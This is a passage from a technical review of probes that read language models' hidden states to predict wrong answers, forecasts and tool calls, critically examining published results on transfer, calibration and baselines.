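| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.24 |

A probe therefore keeps a useful amount of its ability at a cosine of 0.5 but almost none at 0.1. A negative cosine is worse than a cosine of zero, because the probe then ranks wrong answers above right ones.

The weakest assumption is that the clouds vary equally in every direction. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions. In the first, the centres are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1. In the second, the centres coincide and the standard deviation is 0.01. The best probe is (1, 0). A probe of (1, 10) has a cosine of 0.1 to it, but its AUROC is still 0.92 because its large second weight multiplies a number that hardly changes. A low cosine can thus exaggerate the difference between two probes, although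 the usual penalty on large weights makes such an extreme case unlikely.

The formula also covers only ranking, so even a probe with a cosine of 1 might need a new threshold.

### Training on several tasks at once

Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their datasets and tested them on the seventh. Performance still dropped substantially on every held-out dataset, so more varied training data did not produce a direction that works everywhere. They then built a probe for the seventh task by adding the weight vectors from the other six, using labelled answers from the seventh to choose the best proportions. This also performed worse than a probe trained directly on the task. A more complex system, which sent each hidden state to one or more of 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

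One probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as seven separate probes, and so did the sum of the separate probes' weight vectors. Azizian and colleagues take the sum's success as confirmation that the directions are orthogonal and don't interfere with each other. In the simplified model, however, the sum of seven orthogonal vectors of equal length has a cosine of only 1/√7, or 0.38, to each of them. For d = 2, this would lower the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.70, but the observed loss was small. Either the probes have more in common than orthogonal directions would, or the answers to one task vary little along the directions that matter for the others.

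Six datasets may be too few to train a probe that transfers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. In the paper's own experiments, joint training could recover general directions even when probes failed to transfer between individual tasks. The paper argues that general and task-specific directions coexist. That would explain why a probe trained on one dataset fails on others, because nothing in its training favours the general direction over the specific one.

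When a probe ranks answers poorly, a cautious threshold can still limit how many wrong answers it accepts, but it also rejects many correct ones. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep probes trained on six tasks from accepting more than 30% of the wrong answers on a seventh. They used conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from the scores of labelled examples and guarantees the error rate if new data resemble those examples. One version was designed for collections of different tasks.

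| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method met the target on average, but in a fifth of the tests the probe accepted at least 47% of the wrong answers. The multi-task version usually accepted less than 30% of the wrong answers, but it rejected three-quarters of the right ones.

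### Probes trained on true and false statements

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four simple kinds of probe on short statements about six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Then they changed the form of the statements, for example by adding "not" or joining two with "and" or "or".

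Probes trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated statements on more topics in more capable models: none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, a much less demanding test than that of Azizian and colleagues, who compared each transferred probe with one trained on the target task.

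A probe can do worse than chance on negated statements because the cue it learned points the opposite way when a statement is negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on layers 4 to 10 separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions. Probes on the middle layers transferred well. A team that tested only statements without negation could choose layer 4 and miss the problem.

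The reversal can occur without hidden states. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier only on the wording of statements that one number is larger than another, and its accuracy on statements that one number is smaller was 0.00. Published probes had scored 0.07 on this transfer for Llama-2-13B and 0.55 for Llama-2-70B, so the smaller model's probe performed much like the wording-only classifier.

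Bao and colleagues also tested their statement probes on questions, using Llama-3.1-8B. For MMLU, they supplied one right and one wrong answer to each question, so the probes scored prepared answers, not the model's own. The statement probes generally ranked these answers better than probes trained on MMLU did. This is surprising, but the team had chosen the layer by how well it separated true from false statements, which may have put the MMLU probes at a disadvantage.

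Their TriviaQA test is closer to practical use. The model answered each question 20 times, and the team kept only the answers that the probe scored above 0.5, which were 80.3% of the total. This raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%. By these figures, the probe kept about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. Training on the statements therefore helped the probe judge trivia answers, but not enough to catch most errors. Some of this benefit may come from detecting question difficulty, since the figures pool answers to easy and hard questions.

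The two geometry studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states can contain a direction for truth that carries over from statements to trivia, and a probe trained on trivia can still learn a different direction that fails on mathematics. Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, while Azizian and colleagues used layers near the end of their models. Testing the same seven tasks at many layers would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of layer.

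### Which inputs hold up best

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input under matched conditions. Earlier studies often changed the input, the training labels and the test data together, which made it hard to tell which change had helped. The new study used five models with 4 to 12 billion weights and seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-no questions and multiple choice. Most probes were linear, with about 800 to 1,000 training examples per dataset.

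Some of the inputs were raw hidden states. The lookback ratio, another input, compares the attention each part of the model gives to the prompt with the attention it gives to the text already written. "Internal variance" reduces the response to three numbers, two that measure how much the hidden states differ between layers and one that is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The table shows AUROCs for some of the inputs. The familiar-data column averages all five models, while the transfer columns are for Qwen-3-8B alone.

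| Input to the probe | Familiar dataset | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Layer dispersion alone (one number) | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

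Raw hidden states were among the best probe inputs on familiar data and performed almost as well on a new dataset in the same format. Changing the format hurt performance much more. If the clouds were as simple as in the derivation above, a fall from 0.82 to 0.60 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.3.

The probe trained on internal variance lost almost no performance, probably because a probe with only three inputs has little room to learn the peculiarities of a dataset. When the format changed, only internal variance and one of its components beat the averaged hidden states. This supports a narrower claim than Srey and colleagues' conclusion that compressed and structured inputs are more robust in general. The broad pattern was the same for Gemma-3-12B, but the individual inputs ranked quite differently.

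The last row of the table also looks wrong, since a probe should not do better on unfamiliar data. With only one input, a linear probe can learn little more than whether a high number means "right" or "wrong". Srey and colleagues found that this learned meaning was unstable, so probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in almost opposite orders. A probe may therefore appear to do better on a new dataset simply because that dataset happens to fit the meaning it learned.

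More complex classifiers generally transferred worse than linear ones. Asking the model to reason before answering also affected error detection, but the effect depended on the task. On two multiple-choice datasets, one sentence of reasoning made errors harder to detect, although the model's accuracy did not fall. Longer reasoning recovered some of the loss. On competition mathematics, reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the probe's error detection.

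Training labels can also be unreliable. On SciQ, marks based on word overlap with a reference answer agreed with a human annotator only 55% of the time, compared with 94% for marks from a language model. Probes trained on the language model's marks had the highest AUROCs, but they had an advantage because the same model also marked the test answers. Still, labels that are wrong almost half the time are a poor basis for an accuracy probe, which gives some support to Kossen and colleagues' suggestion that noisy marking was one reason their accuracy probes transferred badly.

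The hardest test applied probes trained on all seven short-answer datasets to paragraphs about people, books, cities and other subjects. A language model split each paragraph into separate factual claims, and the probes were used to detect the false ones. The table gives AUROCs averaged over eight domains.

| Signal | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
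| Probe on internal variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities, no training | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples, no training | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

For this shift, the internal-variance probe, which was trained on seven benchmarks, did no better than the entropy of the token probabilities, which is one of its three inputs and requires no labels. For Qwen, a hidden-state probe trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set, but only 0.62 on the eight domains.

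### Probes on features that cause the answer

A feature can correlate with correct answers in the training data without helping to produce them, and that correlation may not hold on other data. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to predict correctness from the features a model uses to produce its answer.

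In one of their tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had shown that a model can do this by checking each limit separately and combining the results. To find the lower-limit check in the hidden states, the researchers copy part of the hidden state from a prompt where the price is below the lower limit into a prompt where it is within both limits. If that part holds the result of the check, the model's answer should change from yes to no. A search procedure adjusts which part to copy so that the model's answers match such predictions as often as possible.

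The main method, counterfactual simulation, applies the same operation to a new prompt. It copies the located part of the new prompt's hidden state into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly, and counts how often the outputs match what the copied value should produce. If they often don't match, the model has probably not solved the new prompt in its usual way, and its answer is more likely to be wrong. Another method, value probing, needs less compute. It trains a classifier to read the result of the check and treats low confidence as a warning.

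Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on five tasks: the price-limit task, picking out the name that occurs only once in a sentence, recalling facts about cities, answering MMLU questions, and refusing to discuss *Harry Potter* when instructed to. They altered each task in two ways that should not affect the solution, such as changing the currency symbol, adding spelling mistakes or translating the names. The table shows the average of the AUROCs they report for each method.

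| Method | Five original tasks | Ten altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first output tokens | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy probe, last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy probe, at the causal features | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Value probing | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The ordinary accuracy probe performed worse than the model's output probabilities once the prompts changed. On rephrased versions of the name task, its AUROC was 0.44, which is worse than chance, while counterfactual simulation reached 0.82. Applying the accuracy probe to the causal features gave about half the improvement of the full counterfactual simulation.

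This is good evidence that causal features still work after superficial changes to a known task. Whether they work on a different task is a harder question and remains open, because the researchers located the features separately for each task and never applied one task's features to another. The simulation also requires several extra passes per answer, which removes the main practical advantage of a probe.

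The main difficulty is that researchers must start with a correct account of the intermediate results the model computes, prompts for which they can work out how changing one of those results should change the answer, and examples the model already answers correctly. These are easy to get for a price comparison. For MMLU, which ranges from algebra to international law, Huang and colleagues knew little more than that the model must choose an option, and counterfactual simulation beat the probability of the first output token by only 0.04 to 0.06. They argue that even this partial knowledge is useful, and that automated tools may eventually provide more.

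Open-ended work is harder still, because tasks such as repairing a program or planning a trip have no agreed list of intermediate results, and two successful attempts may share few steps. Counterfactual simulation also checks only whether a model is following its usual procedure, not whether that procedure suits the situation. In the online shop that resets the shirt's size, the causal features could therefore look normal even though the agent's prediction was false.

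### Which kinds of shift the probes survived

Probes transferred best to new questions that required the same skill and had the same answer format. The general-knowledge probes worked on one another's datasets, and hidden-state probes lost only about 0.03 AUROC when the format stayed the same. Results for negation and rephrasing varied with the model, the layer and whether the probe used causal features. Hidden-state probes trained on short answers predicted errors only weakly on multiple-choice questions or claims in a paragraph, and probes mostly failed to transfer between factual recall and mathematics.

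An agent in a new environment may face several of these changes at once. The cosine similarity between probes can't be used to predict whether an existing probe will work there, because calculating it requires training another probe on labelled answers from the new task, and transfer was supposed to avoid the need for those labels.

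## Probes on forecasts of real-world events

A model may have memorised the answer to a quiz question, but a forecasting question concerns an event that had not happened when the model finished training. The model therefore has to rely on recent news and on what usually happens. This makes forecasts more like an agent's consequence predictions, which also concern something that hasn't happened yet.

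The most detailed experiments with probes on forecasts come from Sarfati and colleagues at two companies: Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the internals of AI models, and Eternis, which built the main forecasting models in the study. Silico, an AI research system made by Goodfire, ran the experiments, and the team reviewed its work. The probe ranked forecasts no better than the model's own stated confidence did, but its probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. (Probes can also have a different purpose. *Reading Between the Tokens* uses them to obtain an election forecast from a model's hidden states, not to estimate whether a forecast is wrong.)

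### Errors caused by chance

A sound forecast can turn out wrong. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, where no further information or training would improve on a forecast of 50%. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, the boundary between the two depends on the information available. For example, an election that looks like a coin toss based on last month's news may be fairly predictable from today's polls.

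Chance limits how high a probe's AUROC can be. Suppose the true probabilities that a model's forecasts are right are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a probe outputs each one exactly. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is only 5/6, or about 0.83, because some forecasts with a 20% probability of being right turn out right and some with an 80% probability turn out wrong. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that nobody knows the limit for real events.

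Chance also makes the training labels noisy. When the less likely outcome occurs, a sensible forecast gets labeled as an error. Each event happens only once, so a probe can learn the odds only by averaging over similar questions.

### The questions and the forecaster

The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset that Chandak and colleagues built from news articles. One language model writes up to three questions from each article, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025 (the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko). A second model discards questions that the article doesn't answer and rewrites those that give the answer away. Of about 745,000 draft questions, 52,183 remained for training. The answers are usually names or places, so lucky guesses are less common than on the yes-no questions that dominate prediction markets.

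The training questions run up to April 2025, when the open model Qwen3 came out. The 302 test questions cover May to August 2025. Most prompts include five news excerpts published at least a month before the question was due to be settled. However, news outlets report some events late, so an earlier article could already contain the outcome. For the test questions, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the earliest date each answer was known, removed questions settled too early, and checked the rest by hand. They skipped these steps for the training questions because of the cost.

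Some test questions still resemble quiz questions. One asks which stadium would host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. Anyone who knows where the two clubs play can narrow the answer to two stadiums, so a model that answers wrongly may simply lack a fact.

Sarfati and colleagues mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which Eternis made by training Qwen3-8B further on forecasting questions. The model reasons in writing, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. Its answers were right about 37% of the time, but the probabilities it gave averaged about 50%. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.6 hardly changed either figure, although repeated forecasts on the same question agreed less and less.

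### Pooling the hidden states of a whole forecast

A forecast may depend on details scattered over thousands of tokens of articles and reasoning. The researchers therefore combined the hidden states of all tokens up to a chosen point, x₁ to x_N, in one of three ways. Mean pooling takes the plain average:

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

Attention pooling takes a weighted average, using a vector q that the probe learns in training:

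a = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_N x_N, where αᵢ = exp(xᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·q)

The weights add up to 1, and a token counts for more if its hidden state points in the direction of q. Covariance pooling records which features occur together:

M = (1/N) Σᵢ (Lᵀxᵢ)(Rᵀxᵢ)ᵀ

The learned matrices L and R each reduce a hidden state to 64 numbers. Each entry of M is the product of one of L's outputs and one of R's, averaged over all tokens, so M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. In all three cases, a linear readout turns the pooled numbers into a probability.

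Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* introduced the third method, covariance pooling, for models of DNA, where a feature may matter only if another occurs at the same place. Suppose one feature marks tokens about a particular candidate and another marks tokens about an official decision. In text A, one token has both features and a second has neither: (1, 1) and (0, 0). In text B, each token has one feature: (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5) for both texts, but the average product of the two features is 0.5 for A and 0 for B, so only covariance pooling can distinguish a decision about the candidate from a decision about something else.

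With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, L and R contain about 524,000 weights, compared with about 4,100 for a plain linear probe. The training set had one forecast for each of roughly 47,000 questions.

The team trained probes for every combination of 36 layers, three pooling methods and seven reading points, 756 in all. They chose covariance pooling at layer 21, read at the end of the reasoning, citing its results on the test questions. Using test data to choose among so many probes can make the chosen probe's scores slightly higher than they would be on new questions.

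### Equal ranking and better calibration

The test used ten forecasts for each of the 302 questions. The researchers also tried the probe on sports questions and on questions from the broadcaster Al Jazeera, neither of which was in its training data.

| Signal | AUROC, test questions | ECE, test questions | ECE, sports | ECE, Al Jazeera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.756 | 0.044 | 0.064 | 0.140 |
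| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.178 |

On the test questions, the probe and the model's stated confidence ranked forecasts equally well, but the probe's ECE was less than half as large. Stated confidence was fairly accurate below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts the model rated at about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those rated at about 0.75 were right 44%.

A conversion table fitted on the training questions may be a simpler remedy than a probe. It could replace 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44, which would keep the ranking and probably remove most of the calibration error. The comparison favours the probe because the researchers fitted it to thousands of known outcomes but left the stated confidence uncorrected. They report no corrected version for forecasts, so the probe's lower ECE is not evidence that the hidden states contain information missing from the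 stated confidence.

The probe's advantage shrank from 0.049 to 0.025 on sports and 0.038 on Al Jazeera, the two new sources. Its ECE on Al Jazeera was more than three times its ECE on the test questions, and the AUROC of the stated confidence fell to 0.587 there, not far above chance. Sarfati and colleagues give no AUROC for the probe on either source, so we can't tell whether it still separated right forecasts from wrong ones, which a low ECE doesn't guarantee.

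Besides coming from a different source, the sports questions had no news articles, and neither did one of the dataset's two Al Jazeera sets (the paper doesn't specify which set produced the figures). These article-free prompts averaged just over 600 tokens, compared with about 2,900 for the test questions. Any loss of performance could come from the new subjects, the missing articles or both.

### Other models and harder mathematics

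The team repeated the experiment on two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI, without training them further. This time they chose the layer and pooling method on separate validation questions, so the test results avoid the selection problem described above.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
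| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Here the probes also ranked forecasts better. But a probe that reads the reasoning may just pick up a draft answer or probability that the model has already written. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the researchers excluded forecasts whose reasoning contained a draft answer and those without a usable stated confidence, which left 423 of 2,960. The probe's lead in AUROC fell from 0.099 to 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111. The interval includes zero, so the remaining lead could be due to chance.

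A control for GLM-4.5-Air excluded forecasts that gave a probability partway through the reasoning. The lead on the remaining 1,747 forecasts was 0.110 (interval 0.069 to 0.149). This is stronger evidence, although the control did not exclude draft answers.

The probes' AUROCs for the two GLM models are close to the 0.758 that Eternis's forecaster reached with its stated confidence alone. Training on forecasts may have taught the forecaster to express in its stated confidence much of the information that a probe would otherwise have to extract from its hidden states. This is only a guess because the models and prompts differ, but a probe on the original Qwen3-8B with the same prompts could test it.

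The researchers also trained separate probes on 3,999 problems from MATH and tested them on harder problems from the AIME and AMC contests. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for a score based on the probabilities of the tokens in the response. For a version of the model trained to state its confidence more accurately, the probe again had the higher AUROC (0.929 against 0.865). But its ECE was worse, at 0.143 compared with 0.125 for stated confidence after a type of correction that the forecasting results did not include.

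These probes transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another, a kind of shift that probes in earlier studies also tended to handle. They were not tested on transfer between forecasting and mathematics. The results pool 580 attempts at 145 problems, and AIME is much harder than AMC, so part of the AUROC may come from telling hard problems from easy ones.

### Answers already in the articles

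Depending on the set of questions, the forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned the eventual answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. An article could mention the answer without revealing the outcome, for example by listing several possible prime ministers, which left the model to choose from a few names.

A probe could use this without any information about the quality of the model's reasoning, by giving high scores whenever the articles contain a strong candidate answer. Sarfati and colleagues don't rule this out. They could have done so by calculating the probe's AUROC separately for questions with and without the answer in the articles.

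Their figures do limit how much this could explain. They sorted the test questions by how uncertain a larger Eternis model was about the answer. The prompt contained the answer for 16% of questions in the least uncertain third and 5% in the most uncertain third. Suppose the overall share is 10%, and the model is right 90% of the time with the answer in the prompt and 30% without it. Then 1,000 forecasts divide up as follows:

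| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the prompt | 90 | 10 |
| Answer not in the prompt | 270 | 630 |

A detector that perfectly identified prompts containing the answer would flag 25% of the right forecasts and 1.6% of the wrong ones. Its AUROC would be 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.016)/2, or about 0.62. For its AUROC to reach 0.756, about 30% of prompts would have to contain the answer, and the model would then be right about 48% of the time instead of 37%.

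The probe must therefore also respond to something else, but that could still be visible in the text, such as the number of plausible outcomes or how much the articles agree. The study doesn't compare the probe with a text-only classifier trained on the same labels. On trivia, such a classifier ranked familiar questions better than Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe did.

Other experiments show that the probe's score depends partly on the articles. The team made 1,792 changes, each removing one article or inserting a false one, and a similar probe's score moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, and the probe still matched the direction of the forecast's change 79% of the time. The researchers describe the probe as a lie detector for reasoning that hides what influenced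 the forecast.

The model accepted the false article on about 84% of questions. If false evidence makes the model more confident and the probe's score rises with that confidence, the probe will not detect the resulting errors.

### Forecasts settled before the reasoning begins

Probes given only the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, as high as the chosen probe's when it was given the reasoning too. Such prompt-only probes can only estimate how hard a question is for the model.

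The chosen probe could in principle also separate right from wrong forecasts on the same question, because each forecast has its own reasoning. According to the paper's appendix, ranking improves with the amount of reasoning read, but the two AUROCs leave little room for improvement. Comparing the ten forecasts within each question would show whether the probe can separate them, but the paper does not report this comparison.

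Reasoning may add little because the model has largely settled on its forecast beforehand. To test this, the researchers made Eternis's 32B model answer immediately. On 67% of the test questions, the immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. Stated confidence was similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90), and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

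The researchers also derived a single-pass signal from the model's immediate answer by calculating the entropy of the probabilities of the eight most probable answers. This resembles semantic entropy but requires no sampling. After reasoning, the model was right on 56% of the questions in the third with the lowest entropy, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the highest. Using a classifier based on this and similar measures to decide when to skip the reasoning saved 30% to 47% of generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

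Even in the third of forecasts with the lowest entropy, 44% were wrong. When an immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from the candidates, and reasoning corrected only 4% of these errors. Sarfati and colleagues attribute the confident errors to the model's ignorance. Similarly, the agent in the online shop may not consider a small shirt at all.

### A probe for the probabilities of dice rolls

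Nobody knows the true probability of most news events, so researchers can't directly check whether a probe recovers it. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths avoided this problem by using dice in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025). They asked Google's Gemma-2-9b for the probability of events such as eight rolls of a ten-sided die adding up to more than 15. They then trained a linear probe to predict the true probability from the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the question.

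The training set had 1,728 questions, each paired with its opposite (for example, rolling a 5 and rolling anything but a 5). The test set had 480 pairs with new combinations, such as six rolls of a six-sided die when the training set went up to only five.

| Estimate | Correlation with true probability, training dice | Correlation, new dice | Mean squared error, new dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.465 |
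| Model's stated probability | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Method trained without true probabilities | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.101 |

The probe fitted its training questions almost perfectly but failed completely on the new dice. Always answering 0.5 would have given a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the probe did much worse than a constant guess. A second version, which predicted the probability instead of its log-odds, also failed.

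Overfitting is the likely cause. Gemma's hidden states contain 3,584 numbers, and the training set has only 3,456 questions, including the opposites. With more weights than examples, the probe could fit noise unless a penalty kept the weights small, and Zhu and colleagues mention no such penalty. The forecasting probe had even more weights, but it was trained on about 47,000 questions, and the team chose the version that did best on held-out questions.

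The hidden states contained usable information about the probabilities, as the last row of the table shows. The method in that row compresses each hidden state to ten numbers without using any true probabilities. It trains one of the ten so that reversing its sign turns the hidden state for an event into the hidden state for the opposite event, then converts that number to a probability.

On the new dice, the method was about as accurate as the model's stated probabilities but more consistent. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to within 0.04 of 1 on average, compared with 0.14 for the stated probabilities. But dividing each pair of stated probabilities by their sum reduced their average deviation to 0.002, without using any hidden states.

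## Probes on a single tool call before it runs

An agent acts mainly through tool calls. A tool call is a short structured command, such as calculate_bmi(weight_kg=70, height_m=1.75), that the language model writes and other software runs. A probe can check the call after the model writes it and before the software runs it.

Several 2026 studies found that probes rank wrong calls above right ones fairly well when the tools are familiar. But simpler signals, such as the probabilities of the call's tokens, have often done as well or better. The studies mostly count a call as wrong when it differs from a reference call, which doesn't show whether the agent could predict what the call would do.

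### Reading the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, built a probe of this kind at Amazon. It takes three vectors from the model's last layer:

- the hidden state at the first token of the function name
- the average of the hidden states over all the argument tokens
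- the hidden state at the closing bracket

The three vectors joined end to end form the input z. A small neural network with 512 hidden units turns z into the estimated probability that the call is wrong:

p = sigmoid(w₂·ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network learn patterns that a linear probe can't. If p is above a threshold chosen on validation data, the system can block the call, ask the user to confirm it, switch to a fallback or have the model write the call again. The experiments measure only detection, so they don't show which of these responses works best.

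The paper's description of the input is inconsistent. Three joined vectors from Llama-3.1-8B would contain 12,288 numbers, but the stated input size is 4,096, the size of one hidden state. An optional step that shortens the input could explain this, or the results may come from a plain average over all tokens, which the paper recommends. The choice probably matters little, because in the paper's comparison of ten ways to combine Qwen-7B's hidden states on shopping calculations, the AUROCs ranged only from 0.716 to 0.721.

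### Wrong calls and wrong expectations

The training data came from Glaive, a public collection of conversations that include tool calls. Healy and colleagues removed each reference call, had the model write its own, and compared the two. They counted the model's call as wrong if the function name or arguments still differed after the software standardised their format.

This labelling does not require anyone to judge the calls by hand. However, the team acknowledges that it can mark a good call as wrong if the reference does the same thing in another way. It also ignores what happens when the call runs. This hardly matters for a calculator, since the right arguments give the right result and nothing else changes.

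Checking a call before it runs matters much more for tools that alter their environment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a user's report that Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant, destroyed his files. A command to create a folder had failed, but the assistant moved the files as if the folder existed. If a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat its name as a new filename, so each file replaces the one before. All but one of the files were overwritten.

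The move commands were correctly formed and would have been right if the folder had existed. A reference call written on that assumption would have matched them, so the label would have been "correct". The assistant's mistake was predicting that the files would end up side by side in a new folder.

### Accuracy and the share of correct calls

Healy and colleagues tested three open models on five calculator-like domains: basic arithmetic, personal finance, health, sustainability and online shopping. They report 2,411 calls per model, although the results for Qwen-7B cover only 2,000. The table compares the probe with a system that approves every call.

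| Model | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy of approving every call | Wrong calls caught | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.57 | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 62% | 34% |

For Qwen-7B, approving every call would have been more accurate than using the probe. Of every 1,000 calls, about 167 would be wrong. The probe would catch 103 of them but also flag about 200 correct calls. That could still be worthwhile if a wrong call is much worse than a question to the user, but the accuracy of 0.74 doesn't show this trade-off.

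The scores may also be too high. The team set aside 20% of the data for testing, which would be about 480 calls per model, but the GPT-OSS and Llama results cover all 2,411 calls. Unless the full dataset was larger than stated, those results include calls the probe was trained on.

The paper reports no test in which a whole tool or domain was missing from the training data. The probe could therefore have learned which tools a model often misuses, much as a question-only probe can learn which subjects are hard. A loan calculator with six arguments, for example, is easier to misuse than a BMI calculator with two. The team lists new tools as future work.

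### Repeated sampling was more accurate

The two baselines had the model write each call several times and measured how well the versions agreed. One compared function names and arguments, and the other measured the similarity of the calls. Both reached an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.95 for all three models, far above the probe's.

The paper nevertheless claims higher recall (the share of wrong calls caught) for the probe, but it compares different quantities. The probe's figures (0.86, 0.73 and 0.74) average recall over right and wrong calls, weighted by their numbers, which is the same as accuracy. The baselines' figures cover wrong calls only. On wrong calls alone, the probe caught fewer than the baselines for GPT-OSS (53% against 79%) and Llama (61% against 73%), and more for Qwen (62% against about 45%).

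The comparison has another problem. Nearly all the baselines' alarms were right, so almost all their mistakes were wrong calls that they missed:

1 − accuracy = (1 − recall) × share of calls that are wrong

For Llama, this gives 0.065 = 0.267 × share, so about 24% of the calls in the baselines' results must have been wrong, compared with 43% in the probe's. For Qwen, the shares are about 11% for the baselines and 17% for the probe. The team evidently scored the methods on different sets of calls for these two models. With the probe's shares of wrong calls and the same recall, the baselines' accuracies would be about 0.89 for Llama and 0.91 for Qwen, still well above the probe's.

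The probe's main advantage is that it needs less computation. The paper reports that the baselines need five times as much, although it describes only three samples per call. Repeated sampling caught fewer than half of Qwen's wrong calls, possibly because the model repeats some errors in every sample.

### The call's own token probabilities

Healy and colleagues left out a baseline that is as cheap as a probe and needs no training. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. The score adds up the surprise of every token in the call:

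−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

Suppose a call has 20 tokens, and the model gives 19 of them a probability of 0.99 and one a probability of 0.5. The negative natural logs of these probabilities sum to about 0.88, of which the 0.5 token contributes 0.69. If that token starts an argument the user never asked for, most of the score comes from the actual error.

This score had an average AUROC of 0.76 across eight models on a mixture of four kinds of task. Semantic entropy from ten samples reached 0.72, or 0.74 when the researchers grouped calls by structure so that the order of arguments didn't matter. Sampling helps less here because tool calls leave a model little freedom. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on ordinary questions, and samples often differed only in punctuation.

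Signs of a wrong call can appear even before the model writes it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged hidden states from a few example requests for each tool, then compared each new request with these averages. A wrong call was more likely when a request was about equally close to two tools' averages, and this measure predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.78 on four models. But each model made only 13 to 61 errors, and a text encoder that saw only the request identified the required tool about as well as the hidden states did.

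### New kinds of error and new tasks

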